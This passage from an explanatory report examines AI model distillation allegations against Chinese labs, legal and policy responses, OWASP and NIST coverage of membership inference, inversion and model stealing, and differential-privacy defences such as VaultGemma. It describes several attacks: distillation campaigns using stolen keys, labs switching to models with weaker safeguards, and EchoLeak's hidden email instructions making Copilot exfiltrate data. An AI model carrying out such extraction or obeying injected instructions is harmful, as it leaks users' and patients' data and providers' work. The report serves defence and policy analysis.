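With the agencies involved, the accusations no longer come only from companies with something to gain. But it is unclear how independent the agencies' findings are, because Anthropic says it shares its own findings with the authorities. The advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI lists GPT-5 among the models it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original R1. The agencies may mean later updates to DeepSeek's models,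 but even then the dates don't quite fit.

The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top generally available model, to train Kimi K3. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and the one it describes is a failed attempt by Zhipu to copy the model's hacking skills. The agencies may have information that Anthropic left out, but the two accounts don't currently support each other on this point.

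The companies' interests are also a reason for caution. Chinese models compete with theirs at much lower prices. Anthropic also has a political interest, because it has long supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, and the success of Chinese models looks like evidence that those limits don't work. In its February report, it argued that this success depends largely on distillation, and that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips. In July, Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company was urging tighter controls on these grounds. Anthropic's findings could still be correct, but it has little reason to play them down.

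The main limitation of these figures is that the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much ability a laboratory gained from them. An exchange might be a one-line question or a long programming session, and some provided no new material to copy. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, and says that most were used to clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. A laboratory could also gain more from a few thousand well-chosen solutions than from millions of routine answers, so the table is a poor guide to which laboratory benefited most.

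Klein told Fox News that Anthropic couldn't precisely quantify the improvement, though he called it "meaningful" and "substantial". In September, Anthropic said its own research had found that distillation could produce significant gains with fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected. It also said that a model trained on Claude's general reasoning could become better at dangerous biological or hacking tasks, even if few of the examples dealt with those subjects. It gave no figures for either finding. An unnamed source close to Anthropic told the Hindustan Times that China was six to nine months behind the United States, and would be more than 18 months behind without distillation. Nobody has explained how the source arrived at these estimates.

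Some American officials doubt how much the copies can do. In his April memo, Kratsios wrote that distilled products could appear comparable on selected benchmarks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He also argued that their abilities might not last as providers got better at blocking the campaigns, Axios reported. His doubts are consistent with the results for imitation models in the previous section, but those models learned from ordinary answers, while these campaigns sought worked reasoning.

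The direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with Claude's answers and once without, and compare the results. Only the accused laboratories could run this test on the models in dispute.

### China's reply and the charge of hypocrisy

The laboratories have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax didn't reply to Fox News in February. After the agencies' advisory in September, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose story appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, according to *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'* (The Straits Times). Alibaba reportedly banned its employees from using Claude after the June accusation, but any company might do the same in a public dispute with a supplier, so the ban isn't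 an admission.

The Chinese government has been more forthcoming. Its embassy called the White House memo "pure slander", PC Gamer reported in *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. The Commerce Ministry answered the September advisory within a day, in a statement translated in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis, that distillation is a neutral technique used throughout the industry, and that American security agencies were intervening in ordinary business on behalf of private companies. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese firms.

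The state-run Global Times objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had published no evidence. This is the strongest of the Chinese objections, because others can't verify the claims from the names of companies, models and dates alone. The reply that distillation is common is weaker, because neither Anthropic nor the agencies dispute that. They object to the fraudulent accounts and broken terms.

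The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. Tom's Hardware reports at least one example in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), citing a claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The comparison is imperfect because many leading Chinese developers publish their models' parameters for others to use, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep theirs private and forbid competitors to train on their models' outputs. Whether Thinking Machines did anything similar to what Anthropic alleges depends on how it obtained Kimi's outputs and on the licence.

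Tom's Hardware also reports critics' broader objection that OpenAI and Anthropic trained their own models on other people's work, including pirated books and text collected from websites, mostly without the authors' consent. Some of that work can be recovered from the models, as the extraction of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed. This weakens the companies' claim to be defending a principle, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns happened. Using stolen cards and relayed customer data would be objectionable even if training on someone else's output were fair.

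### Is it against the law?

In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Aishwarya Tiwari argues that distillation is "not obviously illegal" in the United States and reviews four areas of law that a company might rely on.

Copyright gives developers the least help against distillation. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The text a distiller copies therefore usually has no copyright protection. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a court accepted a developer's defence that training on legitimately obtained books was fair use, but ruled that keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not. A rival could argue that training on a chatbot's answers is fair use too.

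Trade secret law protects information that a company keeps secret. A model's parameters may qualify, but its answers go to any customer who asks. Tiwari suggests that *Compulife v. Newman* might still support a claim. The defendants in that case used a program to collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the court accepted that the database as a whole could be a trade secret, and that collecting it by bot could be improper. A lawyer for the hospital might argue the same about a customer who copied its model through a million queries. The weakness in this argument is that a paying customer has explicit permission to send queries, whereas the website's visitors had only implicit permission to look up quotes.

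Contract law is the most direct tool against distillation today. The major providers' terms forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, so a provider can sue a customer who does. But the contract binds only the customer who accepted it. If a clinic collected the hospital model's answers and sold them to a competitor, the hospital would have a claim against the clinic but perhaps not against the competitor. Resellers create the same problem, because a laboratory that buys saved conversations, as SenseTime allegedly did, may never have agreed to any terms.

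The main American law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits unauthorised access. Tiwari argues that a subscriber with a valid key is using the system as designed, even if for a forbidden purpose. This assumes the account is honest, but the campaigns Anthropic describes involved stolen keys and false identities, so unauthorised access should be easier to argue there. Using stolen credit cards is a crime regardless of how the answers are used. The law is therefore weakest against a competitor who pays for a real account. Winning in an American court would also be of limited use against a company with few American assets.

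### Bills and sanctions

The main proposal in Congress is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the Republican Bill Huizenga introduced in April 2026. A draft described in the Straits Times article *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* would have the government identify organisations in China and Russia that improperly copy American models, then consider sanctions. These could include adding the organisations to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted in favour of the bill. A second bill, the BLADE Act (S. 5252), went to the Senate Banking Committee in August.

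Tiwari listed both bills as still in committee in November. In the middle of that month, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283 and the government to pursue Entity List sanctions against the laboratories.

Both bills apply only to foreign offenders, so they would not cover an American company that quietly distilled another American company's model, or the hospital's competitor across town. Tiwari proposes a narrow federal law against systematic, large-scale copying through authorised accounts, with exceptions for research, compatibility testing and benchmarking. The exceptions matter because many of the studies in the earlier sections involved sending a commercial model thousands of queries.

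The White House has so far relied mostly on cooperation. According to Open Magazine's *White House Warns of Chinese 'Industrial-Scale' Campaigns to Steal US AI Capabilities*, it promised in its April memo to share intelligence with American companies, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun sharing information about suspected campaigns. The September advisory added technical recommendations but no penalties.

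Writers at Just Security, an online journal on national security law, argue that technical defences haven't changed the incentives to copy models, and that the government should use powers it already has, including the Entity List and economic sanctions. Anthropic's account of Zhipu gives this argument some support. Anthropic says that when Fable's safeguards hindered Zhipu's employees, they switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model because they thought the protections there were weaker. Sanctions would penalise copying wherever it took place, but the government would need to be confident about who was responsible, and the public evidence for that still comes mainly from the companies.

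## Which security frameworks cover these attacks, and which leave them out?

Frameworks for machine-learning models have separate entries for membership inference, model inversion and model stealing. Lists for language-model applications mostly mention these attacks within broader entries. The best-known list for agents has no entry for any of the three because its publisher chose to cover only risks specific to agents.

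OWASP, a non-profit known for its Top 10 list of web application security risks, publishes several guides to AI security risks. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025) came out in December 2025, together with an updated guide to agent threats. The third edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications (OWASP, 2026) followed in August 2026. OWASP also publishes the AI Exchange, a long online guide to AI threats and the controls against them, and an older draft Top 10 for machine learning in general.

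The table includes three other frameworks. NIST AI 100-2 is the American government taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues from the first section. ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, maintained by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government. MAESTRO is a method from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It divides an agent system into seven layers, starting with the underlying model, and lists the threats to each.

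In the table, "no own entry" means that no title or summary names the attack, though the detailed text may still mention it. "Absent" means that the text doesn't deal with the attack at all.

| Framework | Membership inference | Model inversion or training data extraction | Model stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2025) | No own entry | No own entry | No own entry |
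| OWASP agentic threats guide (2025) | Absent | One mention, about embeddings | Absent |
| OWASP LLM Top 10 (2023) | No own entry | Within Sensitive Information Disclosure | Own entry |
| OWASP LLM Top 10 (2025) | Only in the references of one entry | Within Sensitive Information Disclosure | Within Unbounded Consumption and Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026) | No own entry | No own entry | No own entry |
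| OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 (2023 draft) | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Own entry, shared with inversion | Own entry, shared with membership inference | Own entry |
| MITRE ATLAS | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry |
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry |
| MAESTRO (2025) | Named threat | Named threat | Named threat |

OWASP does address these attacks, and the agent framework MAESTRO lists two of them, model stealing and membership inference, among the threats to the foundation model. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), the threats guide in the second row, acknowledges that MAESTRO covers both agentic and traditional machine-learning threats, and gives this breadth as one reason for not following it.

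The guide describes 17 threats, from memory poisoning to supply chain compromise, and none of them is a model-layer attack. It mentions inversion only once, in a paragraph on retrieval that advises readers to monitor for "embedding inversion risks" and refers them to the LLM list for details.

The Machine Learning Top 10 gives membership inference its own entry but explains it poorly. It describes an attack in which someone manipulates the model's training data to make it expose sensitive information. That would be data poisoning, since membership inference needs only queries to the model.

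The frameworks also use different names for model stealing, so a search for only one name would miss some of the entries in the table. In its AI Exchange, OWASP called the attack "model theft through use" in 2025 and "model exfiltration" by August 2026, as OWASP's *Input threats* shows. NIST and ATLAS use the term "extraction".

### What happened to model theft

Model Theft, the last of ten entries in OWASP's 2023 LLM list, covered both intruders who copy a model's files and customers who collect enough of its answers to train a copy. OWASP merged the entry into existing categories in the 2025 edition, according to SecureLayer7's *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions [2026]*.

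Copying a model through queries now falls mainly under Unbounded Consumption, the new name for an entry on denial of service. Timeplus, a software company, summarises the entry as covering denial of service, runaway cloud costs and theft by model extraction. The grouping makes some sense because all three can involve someone sending far too many requests, and limiting requests helps against each.

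But copying doesn't always take an unusual number of requests. The *s1* experiment showed that 1,000 well-chosen answers can be enough to improve a capable model. A competitor who bought that many answers from the hospital would look like any other customer and pay for every one. A security team that reads "unbounded consumption" as a warning about large bills would have no reason to look for that competitor.

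OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* also mentions copying, and it warns that "revealing training data can expose models to inversion attacks". The usual concern is nearly the reverse, that inversion reveals the training data.

The example in the same passage is also a poor fit. OWASP says that in an attack called Proof Pudding, disclosed training data allowed attackers to extract and invert a model and get past email filters. According to the public vulnerability record, Proofpoint's filter wrote its scores into email headers, so anyone who collected enough scores could train a copy of the filter and study it to find out which emails would get through. This is model stealing in preparation for evading the filter, and it didn't require reconstructing private data.

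The main text of the LLM02:2025 entry, including its advice and scenarios, doesn't mention membership inference. The attack appears only in the references, which link to the ATLAS pages on inferring training data membership and inverting a model. The Japanese translation, *LLM02:2025 機密情報の開示 (Sensitive Information Disclosure)*, reproduces these references.

The 2025 edition of the LLM list has separate entries for two other leaks. System Prompt Leakage covers the exposure of hidden instructions, and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses covers the recovery of text from embeddings. The older machine-learning list has no entry for either.

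None of the ten headings in the 2026 edition of OWASP's top 10 for LLM applications mentions theft, extraction or inversion. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* puts prompt injection first, then sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. The next three are supply chain risks, poisoning and unbounded consumption, and the last four are misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and careless handling of outputs.

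Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* says the entry now centres on draining the resources of reasoning models and on cost asymmetry, where a request takes little effort to send but a lot of computation to answer. Someone copying the hospital's model wants useful answers and has no interest in making them use more computation, so the higher rank doesn't mean that OWASP now gives model stealing more weight. The details of the entry may still cover extraction, but the headings give a reader much less reason to think of it than they did in 2023.

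### Why agent lists leave these attacks out

OWASP's contributors clearly know about these attacks. John Sotiropoulos, who chairs the agentic Top 10, has written a book on adversarial AI. Apostol Vassilev, lead author of the NIST taxonomy, sat on the Top 10's expert review board. Ken Huang, a core contributor to the threats guide, is affiliated with the Cloud Security Alliance, which publishes MAESTRO.

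The guide says it leaves out all threats that aren't specific to agents because other documents cover them. It acknowledges that agentic applications also face threats to the software, the programming interfaces and the model, and says developers must address these in their own threat models.

Sotiropoulos showed where he thinks the boundary lies when he spoke at NIST in January 2026. In the slides, Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, sorts AI-related threats into four groups:

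| Group | Examples in the slides |
|---|---|
| Traditional cyber | Data theft, phishing, ransomware |
| Predictive AI and machine learning | Data poisoning, fooling a deployed model, data and model extraction, inference attacks |
| Generative AI | Prompt injection, hallucinations, poisoned retrieval data, excessive agency |
| Agentic AI | Tool misuse, abuse of identity and access, insecure protocols, memory poisoning |

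Sotiropoulos's slide places extraction and inference attacks at an earlier stage than chatbots or agents. This fits their history, since researchers developed all three attacks on classifiers and other predictive models, but it is a misleading guide to which systems are at risk today. An agent built on a language model has that model's weaknesses as well as its own. Cooper and colleagues generated nearly all of a *Harry Potter* novel from a language model, and the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported targeted some of the most capable agent models on sale. However, a slide has room for only a few examples per group, and Sotiropoulos also presented the full LLM list, which includes sensitive information disclosure.

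*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* covers only attacks that make a system do something harmful. In it, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write that security changed once AI began taking actions. Their first entry, Agent Goal Hijack, uses the example of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions. When an employee later asks for a summary of the thread, the assistant sends earlier messages and attachments out of the company.

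Private data leaks in that case too, so the agentic list does cover privacy. But the leak depends on an action the assistant should not have taken, and a developer can prevent it by restricting what the assistant may read and send. In a model-layer attack, the customer asks a question the account permits and the model answers it as intended, so the developer has no tool to block and no excessive permission to withdraw.

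Permissions can't protect information once a model has been trained on it. The hospital may have let only cardiologists open a cardiology note, but a model trained on the note doesn't keep that restriction. The AI Exchange notes that, for generative models in general, differences in access rights can no longer be controlled after training.

### What incident records miss

Incidents also influence what gets listed. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say they designed the agentic entries to respond to risks that had already appeared in practice, and they name a specific incident or demonstrated attack for six of the ten. OWASP (2026) says the latest LLM list draws on thousands of real AI security incidents.

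A record of incidents includes only those that somebody noticed. People notice when an agent deletes a company's database, but a membership inference attack on a hospital's model might be a single question about a 54-year-old with chest pain. In the log, it would look the same as the hundreds of real cases that clinics submit. The patient would probably never find out, even if an insurer acted on the result.

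Model stealing leaves more evidence, but mostly when the attacker collects answers on a large scale. Anthropic detected campaigns involving millions of exchanges and thousands of coordinated accounts. One customer collecting a few thousand answers over several months would have been much harder to spot. The incident record would look empty whether these attacks went undetected or were rarely attempted, so we can't use it to determine how common they are.

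However, OWASP ranks risks by practitioner votes as well as incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners put prompt injection first in 2026 for the third time, although a ranking based only on incidents would have been different. Invicti reports that votes and incidents fully matched on only one entry, sensitive information disclosure.

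Expert judgement can therefore raise the ranking of a risk that incident data understates, but the experts evidently didn't think model theft deserved its own entry. The high rank of sensitive information disclosure doesn't show much concern about model-layer attacks either. The 2025 entry's three scenarios are a user who receives someone else's personal data, an attacker who gets around input filters, and a developer who carelessly includes private data in training. Most of the entry applies to any careless handling of data, so a team could take it seriously without considering membership inference.

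### The supplier and the deployer

The people who build an agent often didn't train its model. OWASP's threats guide is for "builders and defenders of agentic applications", such as developers, architects and security staff. Most of them rent a model from a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, so they can't examine its training data, retrain it or change which probabilities the interface returns. The supplier loses money if somebody copies the model, and a novelist will probably blame the supplier if the model repeats a passage from their novel.

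A list for such readers can reasonably leave out these attacks if the supplier deals with them. The AI Exchange shows how the supplier and deployer might divide the work. It recommends checking whether long passages in the output also appear in the training data. This requires an index of that data, which usually only the supplier has. The deployer can screen for private information that its own software puts into the prompt. Either party can limit the number of requests, but the AI Exchange says that a supplier that finds this impractical must clearly delegate the task to the deployer and document the delegation.

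The hospital is a customer of the company that trained the original model and a supplier to the clinics. Neither the original developer, which has never seen the patient records, nor the clinics can test whether the model reveals them. If the hospital sees itself as deploying someone else's model, it may assume that the original developer is responsible for model-layer security, and then nobody handles it.

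The supply chain entries in the agentic documents don't fill this gap. The guide's definition includes "otherwise harmful components", which could cover a model that reveals its training data. But the recommended precautions are mostly ways to detect tampering, such as digital signatures and lists of components. The hospital's model could pass all of these checks and still contain patients' details, since nobody has tampered with it.

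### Is a narrow list a mistake?

A list of ten risks has to leave things out. OWASP's *Resources Library* includes a "crosswalk" that maps 51 generative AI vulnerabilities, drawn from four lists, to other security and compliance frameworks, but a list of all 51 would be too long to remember. The threats guide also argues that elaborate methods can put off newcomers, which is one of its reasons for not adopting MAESTRO. If OWASP repeated the same attack on several lists, it would have to keep every version up to date.

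For many agents, the omission does little harm. A travel company whose booking agent runs on a rented, unmodified model has no private training data to leak and no model of its own to steal. Tool misuse and prompt injection deserve far more of its attention. The omission also does little harm for a growing number of agents that do handle private data. In the slides, Sotiropoulos describes an industry shift towards adapting agents through their memory instead of retraining them. If the hospital kept patient notes in a searchable store instead of training the model on them, the notes could leak only through the software around the model, a problem the agentic list is well suited to.

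OWASP intends readers to combine the lists. The threats guide refers readers to the LLM list, the AI Exchange, ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy, among others. The 2026 LLM list includes mappings to NIST, ATLAS and the agentic Top 10.

The argument against relying on this is that people often pick one list and work through it. It is unclear how many do this, but OWASP encourages it in parts of its presentation. On the web page for its agentic Top 10, OWASP says the list "identifies the most critical security risks facing autonomous and agentic AI systems". A busy manager could reasonably conclude that anything missing from the list is less critical, when some risks were left out only because they were out of scope. OWASP also launched a scheme offering recognition and certification to organisations that put the list into practice. A company with a certificate for its agent may see little reason to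 consult another list.

The cross-references also work better for readers who already know what they are looking for, because a mapping between lists starts from an entry and is of little use for an attack that has no entry on the reader's list. The general references in the threats guide are more helpful, but they omit the Machine Learning Top 10, the only OWASP Top 10 that gives all three attacks their own entries. They also cite the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, although NIST published a newer edition in March 2025.

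The agentic Top 10's narrow scope is easier to defend than the way OWASP presents it. The list doesn't need an entry on membership inference if OWASP opens it by asking developers whether they trained or fine-tuned the model on anything confidential, and refers those who did to the AI Exchange.

### What the hospital would miss

OWASP's threats guide has developers answer six questions about an agent: whether it works out its own steps, relies on stored memory, uses tools, depends on authentication, needs people to be involved, and works with other agents. For the service that the hospital sells to clinics, only two answers are yes. It depends on authentication because clinics log in, and it involves people because doctors read the suggested diagnoses.

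Those answers lead to threats such as stolen identities, overwhelmed human reviewers and users who trust the system too much. The hospital could deal with all of them and still be open to every attack in the earlier sections, because none of the six questions is about the model's training data. The service is barely an agent by the guide's standards, so a careful reader might realise that the guide is the wrong document. That would be less obvious if the hospital also gave its staff a version that can open charts and send referrals. Most of the guide's threats would apply to this version, and a team that had worked through them all could easily think it had finished.

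The table covers both versions and shows what the team would miss if it used only OWASP's agentic documents.

| What could happen | In the agentic documents? | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| A customer who has someone's record learns that the person was a patient | No | AI Exchange, ATLAS, NIST |
| The model repeats details from a patient's notes | No | LLM list, under sensitive information disclosure |
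| A competitor trains a copy on the model's answers | No, though limits on requests may slow it down | AI Exchange, or the 2025 LLM list under unbounded consumption |
| A competitor works out the confidential prompt from ordinary answers | No | LLM list, under system prompt leakage (2025) or hidden context exposure (2026) |
| Someone who has obtained the embeddings of patient notes recovers the text | Only as a reference to the LLM list | LLM list, under vector and embedding weaknesses |
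| A hidden line in a referral letter makes the assistant send out a chart | Yes, as goal hijack | LLM list, under prompt injection |
| A supplier tampers with a tool that the assistant uses | Yes, as a supply chain risk | LLM list, under supply chain |

The request limits in the third row come from the guide's advice on resource overload, which is meant to keep the service running. They would slow down an attacker collecting a million answers, but they would not protect the patient in the first row, because that attack can succeed with one query.

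By adding the LLM list, the team would find most of the missing rows. It could still easily miss membership inference, which the list's 2025 edition covers only through its references, so it would also need the AI Exchange, ATLAS or NIST's taxonomy.

### What European law requires

Using these lists is voluntary, but if the hospital sold its model in the European Union, it would have legal duties whichever list it followed.

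Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including data poisoning, inputs designed to make the model err, and "confidentiality attacks". The article doesn't define that last term, but the Act's introductory text gives membership inference as an example of an attack on a trained model. Model inversion clearly fits the term as well.

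Model stealing is a less certain case. It breaches the model's confidentiality, but the Act mainly protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and a regulator may not do much to protect the hospital's revenue. The hospital would have a stronger reason to act if a thief could use the copy to recover patients' data.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for many high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and the later one is for AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices. Software that suggests diagnoses usually counts as a medical device, so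 the hospital would probably have until August 2028. The hospital would bear the duty as the provider, since it sells the system under its own name.

Data protection law already applies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data, so how it applies to a trained model depends largely on whether the model counts as anonymous. A developer might argue that it does, because a parameter file contains no readable names or addresses.

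The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, rejected that as a general rule in its Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. Regulators have to decide this case by case, considering all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use.

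The opinion lists membership inference, model inversion and the repetition of training data among the attacks that a developer can test against to support a claim of anonymity. This makes them legally relevant, even if they rarely appear in incident records. The opinion also tells regulators to consider who will have access to the model, so the same model might count as anonymous if only a few employees could query it, but not if the hospital published its parameters.

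The Board requires the likelihood to be "insignificant" but gives no number. The models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on hospital records would almost certainly fail if outsiders could extract as much from them as the researchers did. Llemr is harder to judge. The attack by Nemecek and colleagues did little better than guessing, but Knolle and colleagues found that a few patients can still be badly exposed when the pooled result is close to chance. Because the opinion is about the risk to individuals, a low average shouldn't be enough to meet the standard.

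If the model isn't anonymous, the hospital needs a legal basis under the GDPR for holding it and selling access to it, and the conditions are stricter because the data concerns health. The hospital must also be able to show how it decided whether the model is anonymous. If its documents don't show that it took effective measures to make the model anonymous, a regulator can find that it breached its duty of accountability, even if nobody has attacked the model.

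The clinics have some responsibility too. The Board expects an organisation that deploys someone else's model to check whether the developer used personal data unlawfully to train it, and to check more thoroughly when the risk is higher. A clinic can't inspect the hospital's training data, but it can ask which records the hospital used, on what legal basis, and which of these attacks the hospital has tested the model for.

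## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

No defence limits all three attacks. Differential privacy is the only defence with a mathematical guarantee. It restricts what a model can reveal about individual records in its training data, but the model learns fewer facts, and a competitor can still copy the model. To prevent copying, providers hide part of the output and look for coordinated accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI both say this has worked very well, but almost all the evidence comes from their own measurements.

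### Training with noise

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can depend on any one record. Developers usually achieve it with DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which changes ordinary training in two places. Each step goes like this:

1. The program draws a random batch of examples.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each example, which is the change to the parameters that would reduce the loss on that example fastest.
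3. It clips the gradients, shrinking any that are longer than a fixed limit to exactly that limit.
4. It adds the clipped gradients together, then adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise is in proportion to the clipping limit.
5. It divides the result by the batch size and adjusts the parameters.

Suppose the clipping limit is 1 and the model has two parameters. A typical patient's gradient is (0.3, 0.4), with a length of 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. A patient with a rare disease has a gradient of (6, 8), with a length of 10, so clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8). Without clipping, the unusual patient would have moved the model 20 times as far as the typical one. After clipping, no patient can move the total gradient by more than 1, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect.

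The guarantee compares two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that D contains one extra record. For any set S of possible trained models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets how far the two probabilities can differ, and delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for failure. To apply this to membership inference, let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to call the record a member. If the record was in the data, the probability on the left is the attack's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. Therefore

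true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With an epsilon of 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 0.74% of members. With an epsilon of 8, e^ε is 2,981 and the limit is 298%, which is too high to constrain the attack. The same factor limits how much an attacker can learn about one person. The last column of this table assumes the attacker initially puts the chance that the person is in the data at 1%, and both columns ignore delta.

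| Epsilon | Most members an attack can find at 0.1% false positives | Highest probability the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 7% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 97% |

These limits hold for every attack, including future ones, even if the attacker has the model's parameters and all the other records. They also hold for each record separately, so they protect the few badly exposed patients whose risk an average would hide. Because the limits describe the worst case, a model with an epsilon of 8 may still resist every known attack, but its developer would have to show that by testing.

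### What privacy cost VaultGemma

VaultGemma is a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google released in September 2025. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), describes it as the largest model with public parameters yet trained entirely with differential privacy. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens of text as an ordinary Gemma 2 model. Larger batches dilute the noise that differential privacy adds, so each training step used about 518,000 pieces of text, spread over 2,048 of Google's chips.

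The guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most about 1 in 9 billion. It covers individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, which is weaker than covering all of a person's data. In Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that VaultGemma responds essentially as if it had never trained on a fact that appeared in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that appeared in many. They recommend protecting each person's data as one unit where developers can tell whose data is whose. The hospital can tell which notes belong to which patient, and it would need to protect them as a unit because a patient may have dozens.

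To test for memorisation, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues took about a million samples of the training text, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. They found no exact matches, and no near-matches differing by up to 10%. Every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some text. A 50-token prefix can miss memorised passages, as the longer prefixes for *Beloved* showed, but here the test only has to support an existing guarantee.

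The loss in ability was large. The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and McKenna call VaultGemma's results comparable to those of non-private models from about five years earlier. The comparison is fair for the science questions but too favourable for HellaSwag, where VaultGemma did clearly worse than GPT-2. Private training doesn't explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, which also had a newer design and training method. But VaultGemma did especially badly on trivia, where each question depends on a particular fact.

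A private model also makes false claims about facts it failed to learn, instead of leaving them out. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, 2026) had models write encyclopaedia articles and used an automated checker to compare each claim with the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training data was too old to include any of the articles.

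Their fine-tuning experiment, which is closer to the hospital's situation, trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. Of these, 124 were on AI subjects, mostly too recent for the original model to know about. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the model's claims about those subjects were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, while private fine-tuning gave 33.8% with an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% with an epsilon of 8. The stricter private model had apparently learned nothing new about the subjects, even though its training loss had fallen. The differences are small, and the one for an epsilon of 16 could be chance. But when graduate students checked a sample of the better articles, they found support in the source for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and only 32% of the private model's.

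Ramesh and colleagues also tried to teach GPT-2 invented facts over 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With an epsilon of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass to be learned, and with an epsilon of 13 or less, the model learned none of them. A hospital with 100,000 notes should do better, because the experiment had only 580 examples per pass, too few to dilute the noise much. But DP-SGD would still suppress a rare drug reaction that appears in only two notes, because it can't distinguish the reaction from a patient's secret.

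Google's most direct follow-up to VaultGemma is *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026), a conference talk in June that presented a way to fine-tune Gemma models privately with the same software. This would suit the hospital, because the model keeps its general medical knowledge and the privacy guarantee covers the hospital's own records. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning did little damage to what the model had learned earlier. However, it does not protect the original model's training data, and that model may already have memorised private details from the web.

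### Removing duplicates

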